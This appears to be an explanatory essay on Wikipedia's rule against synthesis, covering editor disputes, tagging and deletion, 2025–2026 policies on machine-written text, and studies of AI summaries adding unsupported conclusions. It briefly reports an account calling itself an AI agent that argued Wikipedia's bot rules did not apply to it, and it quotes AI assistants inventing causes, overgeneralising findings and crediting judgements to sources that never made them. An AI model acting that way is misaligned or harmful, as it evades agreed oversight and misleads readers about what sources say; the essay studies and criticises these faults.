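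Other editors concluded that both methods were synthesis. One pointed out that counting every poll once gives them equal weight, which is a judgement about how much each deserves. Professional poll analysts such as Nate Silver adjust for the reliability of each poll before combining them. Andrew Jackson had also fallen from 6th place to 22nd as historians reassessed the presidency, so it is not obvious that a poll from 1948 should count as much as a recent one. The same editor compared this to averaging the 27% of Americans who supported same-sex marriage in 1996 with the 67% who supported it in 2021. The average of 47% is arithmetically correct but doesn't describe opinion in either year.

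The lists also differed in length, because the later polls had more presidents to rank. Thirtieth place is last in a list of 30 but in the third quartile of a list of 44. Another editor argued that no way of combining the polls was obvious, correct and meaningful, and cited the disagreement over the method as evidence. Disagreement seems to me the wrong test in general, since a stubborn editor can dispute anything, but it works here because the rival methods gave different answers and no source favoured either.

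The result also depended on which polls were included. The complainant had been adding British polls because all the earlier ones were American, and each addition could change a president's most frequent quartile. Limiting the table to polls from this century would have removed the oldest judgements, but an editor noted that this was also a form of weighting. That editor would have accepted only each president's highest and lowest rankings, which need no weights but still depend on the polls included.

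Seven editors voted to delete the column. Its defender argued that deleting it was itself synthesis, because outside sources had published combined rankings from much the same data. The others did not see how removing a calculation could add a conclusion. If such rankings exist, an editor can cite them, which makes their publishers responsible for the weights. A research summary that reports what "most studies found" needs the same caution, because it gives a small early study the same weight as a large recent one.

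### Selecting the events

In August 2022, an editor asked Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard whether the article "2019–2021 Persian Gulf crisis" should exist. The editor had little objection to its individual statements, but complained that it combined many separate incidents, almost all of which had their own articles, into one big crisis that did not seem to exist in reliable sources. The article included incidents in the Gulf of Oman, Iran's shooting down of an American drone, an attack on the US embassy in Baghdad and the assassination of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani.

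Another editor found a BBC article titled "Iran and the crisis in the Gulf explained" and concluded that the subject was not original research, at least at first. In this editor's view, the Wikipedia article had collected material that didn't belong, and editors could trim it. A third editor still could not find sources for a distinct crisis and remarked that the Persian Gulf had been stormy throughout its history. Some people had also tried to extend the period in the title to 2022.

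The BBC article is good evidence that a reputable publisher saw a crisis in the Gulf, but not that the crisis lasted until 2021 or included an incident in July of that year. An editor would need a source that gave the crisis the same dates and counted the incident as part of it. The Wikipedia article's title gave the crisis a beginning and an end and connected the events, but a reader could have checked every sentence in the article without finding support for any of this. The editor who raised the question nominated the article for deletion on 6 September 2022, after only two other editors had replied.

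A dispute the following month concerned Wikipedia's "List of sovereign states". The article used two theories of statehood. Under the constitutive theory, a state exists if other states recognise it. Under the declarative theory, it exists if it meets conditions such as having a permanent population. An editor complained that the list admitted Vatican City through recognition, because it lacked a permanent population, and Northern Cyprus through the declarative conditions, because it lacked recognition. To this editor, choosing whichever theory would admit a territory looked like reaching a conclusion.

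A defender replied that each entry required a source that had itself concluded that the state legally existed. If editors enforced that requirement, the entries would not be synthesis, and the theories would only organise them. Someone else proposed dropping the theories and listing whatever independent reliable sources called a sovereign state, with a note where the sources conflicted. The exchange also shows a gap in the argument that "Examples include: A, B, C" draws no inference. The order of the items may not matter, but including A asserts that A is an example, which is sometimes the point in dispute.

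### Whether every juxtaposition implies something

A critic of the strict reading can argue that if titles, lists and single words can all imply conclusions, that reading would forbid articles altogether. Any two adjacent sentences suggest some connection, and no source will have placed exactly those sentences in that order. *What SYNTH is not* concedes that a reader can imagine an insinuation in almost any pair of statements, but it advises editors not to look for one. According to the essay, if a juxtaposition really is synthesis, the insinuation will be obvious to everyone, and doubtful cases are just unclear writing.

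Every juxtaposition implies something, but usually only that both facts are relevant to the topic. Giving Marie Curie's places of birth and death together implies only that they belong to the same life, which the sources already state. The strict reading forbids only conclusions that no source has stated, so it allows most juxtapositions, and the argument that it would abolish articles fails.

The essay's test is too lenient. DiCaglio and Mailhos say the passage about Steve Jobs and the fruitarian diet misled readers, but editors on the talk page denied that it was original research. An insinuation can influence many readers without being obvious to everyone, and its writer may be the least likely to notice it. A more useful test is whether someone can state the suggested conclusion in a sentence, and whether the facts would belong together without it.

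Two tables of blood types in an article about white Mexicans fail that test. An editor complained to Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard in January 2025 that none of the three cited sources connected the figures to white Mexicans. One was a Spanish blood bank's information page that didn't mention Mexico. The tables were relevant only if blood type indicated European ancestry. Their author replied that the article already warned readers not to treat blood type as a proxy for race. But that warning removed the only reason for including the tables, and including them still implied that blood type indicated ancestry.

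The "Historical differences" section of the article on the musical *Hamilton* is harder to judge. An editor objected in Wikipedia's *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 39* that many of its statements cited works of history rather than reviews of the musical. One sentence began with "However" and reported that Alexander Hamilton had remained close friends with George Washington. Under that heading, readers will take the fact as a correction of the musical. A strict editor would want a source in which a critic or historian makes the comparison. A permissive editor could answer that anyone can watch the musical, read the history and see that they differ, just as anyone can see that two newspapers give different sizes for a crowd. That defence works only if the musical shows a break between the two men so plainly that an editor doesn't have to interpret a scene to find it.

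The strict reading is hardest to apply to sentences that summarise a paragraph. In the article on the video game *BioShock*, an uncited sentence introduced a group of sourced criticisms with the statement that reviewers had pointed out "a few negative issues". An editor asked the noticeboard in January 2025 whether such a sentence was original research. Some replied that it was fine, because the introduction to any Wikipedia article summarises what follows in the same way. Another called it borderline because no source had stated that conclusion.

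One editor who accepted summary sentences in general still objected to "a few". The criticisms below the sentence show that reviewers found faults, but they can't show that the faults were few, because whoever wrote the paragraph chose how many to include. That editor suggested "Negative issues highlighted by reviewers included", which introduces the same criticisms without estimating their number. The editor who had called the sentence borderline made up an example of a worse one, that critics "generally disliked" some feature of the game. Quoting three critics who disliked it, however accurately, would not support that claim. An editor would need a source that described what critics in general thought.

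## How editors enforce the ban

Nobody at Wikipedia has the job of ruling on whether a passage is synthesis. Any editor may challenge a sentence and any other editor may defend it, and if they can't agree, they ask more editors. Suppose an article about the invented plant contains the sentence "The cuts in inspectors caused the rise in reported accidents", with Source 1 and Source 2 cited after it. An editor (the challenger) reads it and suspects synthesis.

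### Checking and changing the sentence

The challenger first reads both sources. Neither mentions a cause, which is enough for an objection. Wikipedia's verifiability policy then puts the burden of proof on the editor who wants to keep the sentence. A quick search is still worthwhile, since a report in which an accident investigator blamed the cuts would settle the dispute.

If the search finds nothing, the challenger can reword the sentence, remove it or tag it. Rewording is probably best here, because the four figures are useful and only the claim about a cause lacks a source. The challenger may also delete the sentence, because the verifiability policy lets editors remove material that needs a citation and has none, and citing two sources that don't contain the claim is hardly better. If the sentence had blamed a named manager, the challenger would have had to delete it immediately, because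 the policy requires editors to remove contentious, badly sourced claims about living people without waiting for a better source.

For ordinary material, Wikipedia's essay on handling original research suggests tagging the statement, waiting seven days for someone to supply a source, and removing the statement if nobody does. It recommends immediate removal only for claims that are clearly false, ridiculous or offensive. The essay is advice, so an editor who deletes the statement on the first day breaks no rule. Waiting makes the most sense when the challenger can't get one of the sources or thinks a better one probably exists.

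The same burden applies if the writer restores the sentence, and the same two citations don't meet it. The essay also advises editors to warn people who add original research, and says that administrators, the editors who can block accounts and delete pages, may block those who persist.

### What the tags mean

A tag is a short notice that an editor adds to an article to mark a problem. Some tags appear within a sentence and others as a banner above a section or a whole article. Four of them could come up in the plant dispute:

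| Tag | What an editor who adds it asserts | Fit with the plant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Citation needed | The statement needs a source and has none | Poor, because it has two citations |
| Failed verification | The editor has read the cited source, which does not support the statement | Good |
| Original research | The editor believes that no reliable published source contains the statement | Good, if a search has found nothing |
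| Synthesis | The article or section may combine material that is not about its topic | Right fault, but a misleading description |

The failed verification tag is the easiest to justify. CAPipedia's *Template:Failed verification/doc*, a copy on another wiki of Wikipedia's instructions for the tag, sets four conditions. The statement must have a citation, the editor must have checked the source, the source must not support the statement, and the source must still contain something useful on the topic. In the instructions' example, an article says that 26% of statistics are made up, but the cited source reports only that people make up statistics, without giving a percentage. If the source has nothing to do with the article, the editor should delete the citation and ask for a new one.

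The plant sentence meets all four conditions, but the tag would also be correct if the writer had invented the claim, misread a table or cited the wrong page. The tag shows only that the claim is missing from the cited source, so counting these tags doesn't measure how often synthesis occurs.

The synthesis tag ought to be more specific, but its standard wording describes only some cases of synthesis. According to CAPipedia's *Template:Synthesis/doc*, also a copy, the banner warns of "material which does not verifiably mention or relate to the main topic". This describes the Harvard manual in the dispute between Smith and Jones, but not the plant example, where both sources are about the plant and only the causal link is missing. A reader who takes the banner literally in the plant example will look for an irrelevant source and not find one.

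The challenger therefore needs to explain the tag on the article's talk page. The synthesis banner links to a section there named "Synthesis", if someone has created one. Under the instructions for the failed verification tag, editors should explain in detail whenever the mismatch isn't obvious. For the plant, three sentences would be enough to show the writer what to look for: "The article says the cuts caused the accidents. Source 1 covers only inspectors and Source 2 only accidents. Does any source connect them?"

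An unexplained tag is much easier to remove. For tags that need a supporting discussion, an older copy of Wikipedia's help page *Help:Maintenance template removal* lets any editor without a conflict of interest remove the tag if nothing else supports it and either the tagger never started a discussion or the discussion has gone quiet. The page's examples are tags for bias and conflicts of interest, so the rule may not cover synthesis tags. An editor can also remove a tag that reasonably appears to be a mistake, preferably after asking the person who added it.

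But under the guidance on the same page, editors should not remove a tag if they don't understand the problem, or only because the tag is old. An unexplained synthesis tag is hard to understand, so successive cautious editors may well leave a five-year-old banner in place if there is no discussion explaining it.

### Asking other editors

If the writer and the challenger still disagree after a few exchanges, either can take the sentence to the no original research noticeboard. The editors who reply have no special authority, but they can help because most of them have no stake in the article and have seen similar disputes before. A good request quotes the sentence and the relevant passages from the sources, so that people can answer without reading the whole argument.

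The replies don't always settle the dispute. The discussion of Seneca's mouse ended without a formal decision, and the argument over the Cass Review eased only when someone found a newspaper article that made the connection. Finding such a source is often the best result, because editors no longer need to argue about the inference.

A request for comment is more formal. An editor puts a specific question to the wider community, and others argue for or against it, usually for several weeks. An uninvolved editor can then close the discussion by stating the outcome. The closer is supposed to judge the arguments by Wikipedia's policies, not just count votes, so a majority that favors the plant sentence shouldn't prevail if none of them can produce a source. In practice, a closer will find it hard to overrule a large majority on a question as uncertain as whether "as" means "because".

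### When the whole article is at fault

Now suppose the writer creates a separate article called "Safety staffing crisis" about the same plant. Removing one sentence won't help, because the title makes the connection and the article has no other subject. Editors raised the same problem with the article about a Persian Gulf crisis on Wikipedia's No original research noticeboard.

The challenger can nominate such an article for deletion. *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, a report from the German technology news site Heise, describes the normal procedure as a seven-day discussion that must reach consensus. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) noted in *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* that editors may also merge the article into another, cut it down to a few sentences or move it out of the encyclopedia as a draft. For the plant, a merger would be sensible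 because the figures for inspectors and accidents belong in the main article whether or not anyone has connected them.

Administrators can also delete articles by two faster routes, either after a waiting period if nobody objects ("proposed deletion") or without waiting ("speedy deletion"). The essay on original research suggests that speedy deletion may suit whole articles of original research with no citations. But Wikipedia's criteria limit speedy deletion to a fixed list of cases, and it is meant for pages with no practical chance of surviving a discussion. Synthesis rarely looks that hopeless, because an article built from it may have a citation after every sentence, and an administrator would have to read the sources to see what was wrong.

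### How well the system works

The available figures are mostly counts of tags. In October 2011, The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write about the project, reported that almost 10,000 articles were tagged for original research, over 8,500 for disputed neutrality and over 5,500 for disputed accuracy. The synthesis tag puts an article in the same category as other suspected original research, so the number of articles containing synthesis can't be determined from the total.

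Editors have done much better with articles that have no sources at all. According to The Signpost (2026), more than 314,000 articles were tagged for this fifteen years earlier, and about 39,000 were left at the start of a recent campaign to clear them, a fall of almost 88%. These tags are far easier to clear, because they stop applying as soon as an editor adds a single reference, which can be done without checking most of the article. To clear a synthesis tag properly, an editor has to read every source behind the disputed passage and then decide what the passage implies.

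The number of original research tags is an uncertain measure of how much synthesis Wikipedia contains. It misses synthesis that nobody has noticed, and it includes mistaken tags and tags that editors forgot to remove after fixing the problem. If the number fell, articles might have improved, or editors might just have tagged less.

Researchers have also used the tags to train software. *Automatic Quality Assessment of Wikipedia Articles* (2023), a systematic literature review, lists several attempts to predict quality flaws, including one on verifiability flaws in the Spanish Wikipedia. *Wiki-Reliability* (2021) offers a much larger collection for this purpose. It labels almost a million versions of articles as positive or negative examples of the ten most popular tags for reliability problems. Each example includes the article's full text and 20 other features from the record of the edit.

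A program trained on such a collection can learn what tagged articles tend to look like, which could help editors decide where to look first. But a program given only the article and its editing record cannot determine what the cited sources contain. If Source 1 had blamed the accidents on the cuts, the plant sentence would be an acceptable paraphrase, but the program's input would be the same. The labels also come from editors who disagree about synthesis, so a program that reproduced them perfectly would reproduce the editors' mistakes.

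None of these figures measure how reliably editors agree. To measure that, several editors would have to judge the same passages independently, and someone would have to compare their agreement with the level expected by chance. Noticeboard threads can't replace such a test, because people bring only disputed passages there and each reply may influence the next. Until someone reports such a test, the rate at which Wikipedia editors agree on synthesis is best treated as unknown, which matters to anyone who hopes to use their judgements as a standard for checking AI summaries.

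### The first rules on machine-written text

This kind of enforcement assumes that writing a paragraph takes roughly as much effort as checking one. Someone using a language model can produce a long article with citations in a minute, and other people may then have to spend hours reading the sources to check it.

Editors adopted a new criterion for speedy deletion in August 2025. According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, maintained by editors who deal with AI-written text, the criterion applies when a language model is the only plausible origin of a page and it is reasonable to assume that no person properly reviewed the text. *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, a summary on the technology news site Slashdot, lists evidence that qualifies, including leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and citations to papers that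 don't exist or are irrelevant, such as research on beetles in an article about computer science.

The criterion relies on these signs because an administrator can recognise them quickly. But they indicate carelessness, and an article that cites real, relevant sources and adds a conclusion of its own may show none of them.

The next rule, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, contained a single instruction, that editors should not use these models to generate new articles from scratch. It became a guideline on 24 November 2025, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models. At the time it did not mention existing articles, so an editor could ask a chatbot for three new paragraphs on the plant's safety record and add them to the article without breaking the guideline, though the ordinary rules on sources still applied.

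### What Wiki Education found

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how its staff, who work with student editors, used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to check all 3,078 new articles created through its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, just under 6%, and none from before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles against their sources.

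The reviewers had expected to find invented citations, but only 7% of the flagged articles (about a dozen) had any. The rest cited real and relevant sources. But more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification because they contained plausible sentences whose information was not in the cited source. In most of the flagged articles, "nearly every cited sentence" had this fault. The reviewers noted that most of the edits they reverted had seemed acceptable on a quick reading.

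These results show why checking that a citation exists is a poor test. They are less informative about synthesis, because the staff did not report how many of the failures were conclusions drawn from several sources and how many were inventions or facts with the wrong citation. The staff also checked only the articles that Pangram had flagged, so there is no failure rate for articles that students wrote without a chatbot. The articles date from 2025 or earlier, and Wiki Education warns that its findings may not hold throughout 2026, when people have much stronger models to write with.

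The staff spent far longer cleaning up the articles than the students had probably spent writing them. The staff moved recent work back to the students' practice pages, cut some articles to a few sentences and proposed others for deletion. Other editors objected to several of the proposed deletions, even though the articles consisted of invented content.

In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education checked students' edits in near real time and emailed anyone whose text Pangram flagged as AI-written. Based on the earlier trend, it had expected about 25% of participants to add AI-written text to live articles, but it found that 5% did. The emails and a new training module may well explain the difference, but the 25% was a projection and there was no comparison group. Staff allowed flagged text back if the student's instructor could vouch for its accuracy and find each fact in its cited source.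 Many instructors tried this and concluded that the text could not meet that standard.

### The March 2026 rule

On 20 March 2026, editors replaced Wikipedia's one-line guideline on writing articles with large language models. The new, much broader guideline bans using the models to "generate or rewrite article content", on the grounds that the resulting text often violates the core content policies. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) noted in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* that press coverage connected this reasoning to the ban on original research as well as to verifiability.

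The guideline has two exceptions. Editors may have a model translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, provided they follow separate guidance on translation. They may also ask a model to suggest corrections to their own writing and accept some after review, provided the model adds no content of its own. The first version of the guideline allowed "refinements", but the text reprinted on 21 April in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) has the narrower term "basic copyedits".

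The guideline also warns that a model can go beyond what an editor asked for and change the meaning of the text so that the cited sources no longer support it. A model asked to make the four plant figures read more smoothly might join them with "as", and the editor could easily accept the change as an improvement in style.

404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported a vote of 40 to 2, which is consistent with the statement in Adair (2026), *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that more than 40 editors took part. Bluerasberry and colleagues called the result a "SNOW-like consensus", editors' slang for a proposal whose opponents have almost no chance of prevailing (from "a snowball's chance in hell"). An earlier attempt at a fuller guideline had failed. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the successful one, told 404 Media that reports about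 AI text had since begun to overwhelm editors and that cautious optimism was giving way to "genuine worry".

That month, editors also for the first time blocked an account that described itself as an AI agent, TomWikiAssist. It claimed to run on Claude, had written a new article, and argued that Wikipedia's rules for bots should not apply to it. Bluerasberry and colleagues thought a person had probably set it up. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can work around the clock and cause far more disruption than a human editor, even one who uses a language model.

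The guideline does not let editors punish someone just for sounding like a chatbot, because some people write that way. They need more evidence than style, and should consider whether the text complies with the content policies and what else the person has recently edited. So they still have to read the sources, at least until they have established that the person used a model.

Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors may undo a series of someone's edits without reviewing each one. The person must have been blocked for using AI, become inactive, admitted using AI and agreed to a clean-up, or been the subject of a noticeboard discussion that approved the removal. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that were very probably machine-written. If the person is the only significant contributor to an article, editors can propose deleting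 the whole article, and an administrator may delete it if nobody objects within five days.

This goes further than the usual burden of proof. The challenger in the plant dispute had to read two sources before objecting. An editor using presumptive removal can delete text without finding an unsupported sentence, so some accurate paragraphs will be lost. Any editor may restore one, but they must first check it closely against its sources, rewrite whatever doesn't comply and take responsibility for the result.

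## How AI summaries add conclusions

Editors, journalists and researchers who check machine-written text have recorded many added conclusions, though seldom under that name. They often count them together with fabricated facts, which are a different fault. A model fabricates when it invents a detail, such as a date, quotation or reference, that no source contains. For example, if a summary said the hypothetical plant had 9 inspectors in 2023, the number would be a fabrication because Source 1 has no figure for that year. An added conclusion starts from facts in the sources.

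A single sentence can both cite a source that doesn't exist and add a conclusion that a real source wouldn't support. Wikipedia's advice page on spotting undisclosed chatbot text, *Signs of AI writing*, quotes an August 2025 addition to the article on a restaurant in Adelaide. According to the addition, ABC News had mentioned the restaurant in coverage of incidents nearby, "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue". The reference for this sentence did not exist, and even real coverage of incidents nearby would not have established that the restaurant was well known.

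Researchers had already described such conclusions in 2024, in models that few people still use. Shao and colleagues presented STORM, a system that researches a topic online and writes a long, Wikipedia-style article about it. Experienced Wikipedia editors found links between unrelated facts in its articles. The same year, Ramprasad and colleagues studied model-written summaries of conversations. They called details that a conversation made plausible but that nobody in it had stated "circumstantial inference". For example, if a caller mentions that she is at the airport and asks what time dinner is, a summary might report that she has just flown home.

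### The kinds of added conclusion

Many of the clearest examples come from two studies in which journalists checked AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The BBC published the first, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, in February 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then repeated the study with 22 organisations in 18 countries and published the results as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

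Some added conclusions present one event as the cause of another. The German broadcaster ZDF asked Microsoft's Copilot whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Copilot's answer linked the dispute over the gesture to Musk's resignation as an adviser to President Trump, implying that the dispute had caused the resignation. It cited ZDF as the source, but the cited page was a photo gallery that did not specifically address the question.

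Getting the order of events wrong can mislead in the same way. ChatGPT told the BBC that police in Merseyside had reopened a murder investigation "following" the exoneration of Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was under way. The BBC journalist who reviewed the answer called it materially unfair to the police, presumably because it suggests that they looked for another culprit only after a court cleared Sullivan.

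Claims of significance or trend usually appear as comments at the end of a sentence. A September 2024 version of the article on Catalonia's statistical institute reported its foundation in 1989, "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". A March 2025 draft about the linguist Jacques Blois mentioned that a journal had cited his work in 2004, "confirming its relevance in modern research". But people also cite work in passing or to criticise it, and a single citation can't show which. According to Wikipedia's advice page, such comments are usually synthesis or unattributed opinions. They are synthesis if the writer infers the importance from the facts, and opinion if the writer only asserts it.

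A summary can also make a broader claim than the finding it reports. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example about the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original abstract concluded that two specified weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period, and added a judgement about safety that was not in the quoted conclusion.

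Models generalise opinions too. A December 2025 version of the article on a toy called Rubik's WOWCube described how "toy industry publications such as" two named magazines had presented it. "Such as" implies that others had done the same, but the article cited only those two.

A summary can also add a conclusion by merging two people or things. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. Both numbers were in the cited source, but 219 was the total number of disasters recorded. Researchers had enough information to study 29 of them in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. By merging the recorded disasters with the studied ones, ChatGPT implied that climate change had worsened about 11% of the events studied, when the correct figure was 86%.

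Google's Gemini merged the reason for a policy with its scope in an answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, which described American tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking, not as a tax on goods containing the drug. AI summaries can also attribute one person's words to another. ChatGPT attributed a quotation to President Zelensky that came from Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, who had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair".

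The remaining kind of added conclusion is a judgement credited to a source that did not make it. Asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the "critics" who argued that his reforms had undermined democratic institutions, though SVT had taken no such position. In an answer to the BBC, the search assistant Perplexity credited the UK's Covid-19 inquiry with calling the early response in Wales "passive, slow and disjointed", but a lawyer for bereaved families had said this at a hearing.

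Perplexity attributed the lawyer's opinion to the wrong speaker, but the opinion was in the source. Assistants also add judgements that no source made. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, ChatGPT cited RTBF for the claim that the methods were "simplistic, even flawed", words that RTBF had not used. Copilot ended an answer about Keir Starmer's promises to voters by calling them "a comprehensive plan". It cited nobody for this, but three of the answer's four sources were BBC pages, so readers might attribute the judgement to the BBC.

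### Overgeneralised summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee report the most detailed figures on any one of these kinds. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The abstracts came from 100 papers in general science journals and 100 in medical journals. The older models date from early 2024 or before, and Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer ones in March 2025.

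They classified a conclusion as "generalised" if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity (as in "parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared each summary with its original to see whether the summary's conclusion was broader. This comparison tests whether a summary is faithful to the original, not whether its conclusion is true.

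Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table gives the share of summaries that did, first for a plain request and then for a request with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means there is no figure.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
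| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

These are net figures. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o generalised 48 conclusions that were restricted in the abstract and restricted 3 that were general, which raised the number of general conclusions from 20 to 65.

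Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the three Claude models produced generalised conclusions at a rate that differed from the abstracts' by a statistically significant margin. This is weak reassurance about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced them at twice the abstracts' rate, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

Some of this study's headline numbers sound larger than they are. Peters and Chin-Yee report that Llama 3.3 was 39 times more likely to generalise than the abstracts, but that figure compares odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the table, 89% of the model's summaries generalised, compared with 20% of the abstracts, which is about four and a half times as high a share.

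The definition of a generalised conclusion also covers some changes that few readers would notice. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of early heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Peters and Chin-Yee count this change as a generalisation because the past tense confines a result to the people studied, but a Wikipedia editor would probably call it a paraphrase.

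Recommendations are much clearer cases. Claude 2 turned one abstract's statement that the findings had "immediate implications for government communicators" into advice that communicators should consider more formal designs. The four older models turned a description into a recommendation in at most 5% of their summaries, whichever request they received, so the high percentages in the table come mainly from changes of quantity and tense, some serious and some trivial.

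Peters and Chin-Yee compared three models' summaries of the 100 full medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise new studies for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' summaries, which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. The study did not test writers in university press offices, who might well have done worse than the experts.

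### News answers

In the BBC study, journalists reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news in December 2024. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers. The category closest to added conclusions was editorialisation, which the BBC defined as comments and descriptions that the facts in the source don't support. The journalists found significant editorialisation in more than 10% of answers from Copilot and Gemini, 7% from Perplexity and 3% from ChatGPT.

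They also noticed that the assistants often ended with a conclusion of one or two sentences, which rarely had a citation even when the rest of the answer did. Perplexity ended an answer about the Middle East by calling Iran's missile attack "a calculated response to Israel's aggressive actions". None of the answer's sources described either country's conduct in those terms. The BBC warned that an answer can mislead even if each of its sentences is accurate.

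For the EBU study, the 22 organisations put 30 shared questions to the free versions of the same assistants in May and June 2025, in 14 languages. Each question asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers. The overall result, significant problems in 45% of them, became the headline, but most of the categories behind it mix several faults:

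| Category | Answers with significant problems | What the category includes |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | Claims missing from the cited source, and answers with no source at all |
| Accuracy | 20% | Outdated facts, wrong numbers and invented quotations, but also false causal links |
| Context | 14% | Missing facts or viewpoints |
| Opinion given as fact | 6% | Somebody's view with no owner, or the wrong one |
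| Editorialisation | 6% | Added words that imply a judgement the source did not make |

The editorialisation figure represents 141 of the 2,221 answers that used or claimed to use the broadcaster's material. It is the only one of the five figures that consists mostly of added conclusions, but it still excludes many of them. These include the causal link between Musk's gesture and his resignation, which the EBU discusses under accuracy, and the merged totals for weather disasters, which the EBU discusses under context. The figure also excludes judgements that readers could not have mistaken for the broadcaster's own.

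Reviewers may also have applied the category differently. The rate ranged from 2% at one organisation to 15% at another, though the EBU warns that each organisation rated only about 120 answers. One Dutch reviewer objected to the word "positive" in an answer about "positive steps" against climate change. A less strict reviewer might have accepted it.

The BBC's part of the two studies suggests some improvement. Between the rounds, significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37% of answers, and problems telling opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Editorialisation also fell, and reviewers had the impression that answers ended with fewer opinionated conclusions. But the rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers, and the BBC changed which products it tested between them, for example from the Enterprise version of ChatGPT to the free one.

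### Research agents

A research agent is a language model that searches, retrieves documents and runs other tools before it writes a report. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 198 questions that real users had asked about cryptocurrency. A language model split each answer into short factual claims, compared them with everything the agent had retrieved, and classified each claim as exact, derived or fabricated. Exact claims have direct support in the retrieved material, derived claims follow from it by combining figures or by simple reasoning, and fabricated claims have no support in it.

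Across five models, only 1% to 5% of the claims were fabricated, while 23% to 33% were derived by inference. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the figures were 1.6% and 32%. Unlike the news studies, this one counts the two kinds of claims separately.

Eswaran and colleagues treat the derived claims as sound, and many must be sums or comparisons that a Wikipedia editor would accept as routine. "Reported accidents per inspector tripled" would count as derived. The claim that the cuts caused the accidents is harder to classify. A strict grader would call it fabricated because nothing in the sources supports it, but a lenient one might accept it as simple reasoning. The percentages therefore don't measure how many unjustified conclusions the agents added, and a reader would have to check between a quarter and a third of the claims to find out.

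Some of the questions are almost impossible to answer without adding a conclusion. One user asked, "Why is $aster going up?" An agent can retrieve the token's price and the week's news about it, but unless somebody has published an explanation, it has to connect the two itself.

Eswaran and colleagues also sorted faulty answers into seven types, none of which is an unsupported causal link. The closest is "overconfident prediction", a strong claim without enough evidence, which a classifier found in at most 1% of any model's answers. The classifier much more often found answers that left out a risk or mechanism readers needed (10% of GPT-5.2's answers) or failed to reconcile conflicting sources (6%). An agent that retrieves two different record prices for a token and reports one without mentioning the conflict is, in effect, treating that source as correct.

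### What later models do

The large counts all describe old models. The EBU was still using its October 2025 results when it lobbied on AI and news at a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The best evidence on the models of late 2026 is what Wikipedia's editors have noticed.

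In October 2026, Wikipedia's advice page listed the five most common signs in new AI-written text, apart from the unmistakable ones. Two concern formatting and the notes editors attach to their changes. The other three are a disclaimer about which sources were available, vague expressions of connection, and a stock emphasis on who has covered the subject.

Describing a connection vaguely often makes a text claim less than its source does. A July 2026 draft about the musician Hans Vermeersch described him as "associated with" an orchestra, though a review mentioned later in the draft identified him as its composer and conductor. Vague wording can also suggest something the sources may not support. A March 2026 draft about a patent said that environmental organisations had mentioned the inventor "in connection with environmental award recognition". Many readers will take this to mean that the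 inventor won an award, but the sentence doesn't state that, so there is no definite claim to compare with a source.

Newer chatbots that search the web tend to attach their own analysis to named sources. The advice page gives the example "Roger Ebert highlighted the lasting influence" and warns that the source may contain nothing close to it. In older AI text, comments on significance typically had no citation, so readers could see that one was needed. A comment attributed to a critic looks like a report of what the critic wrote, and readers have to open the source to find out whether it is.

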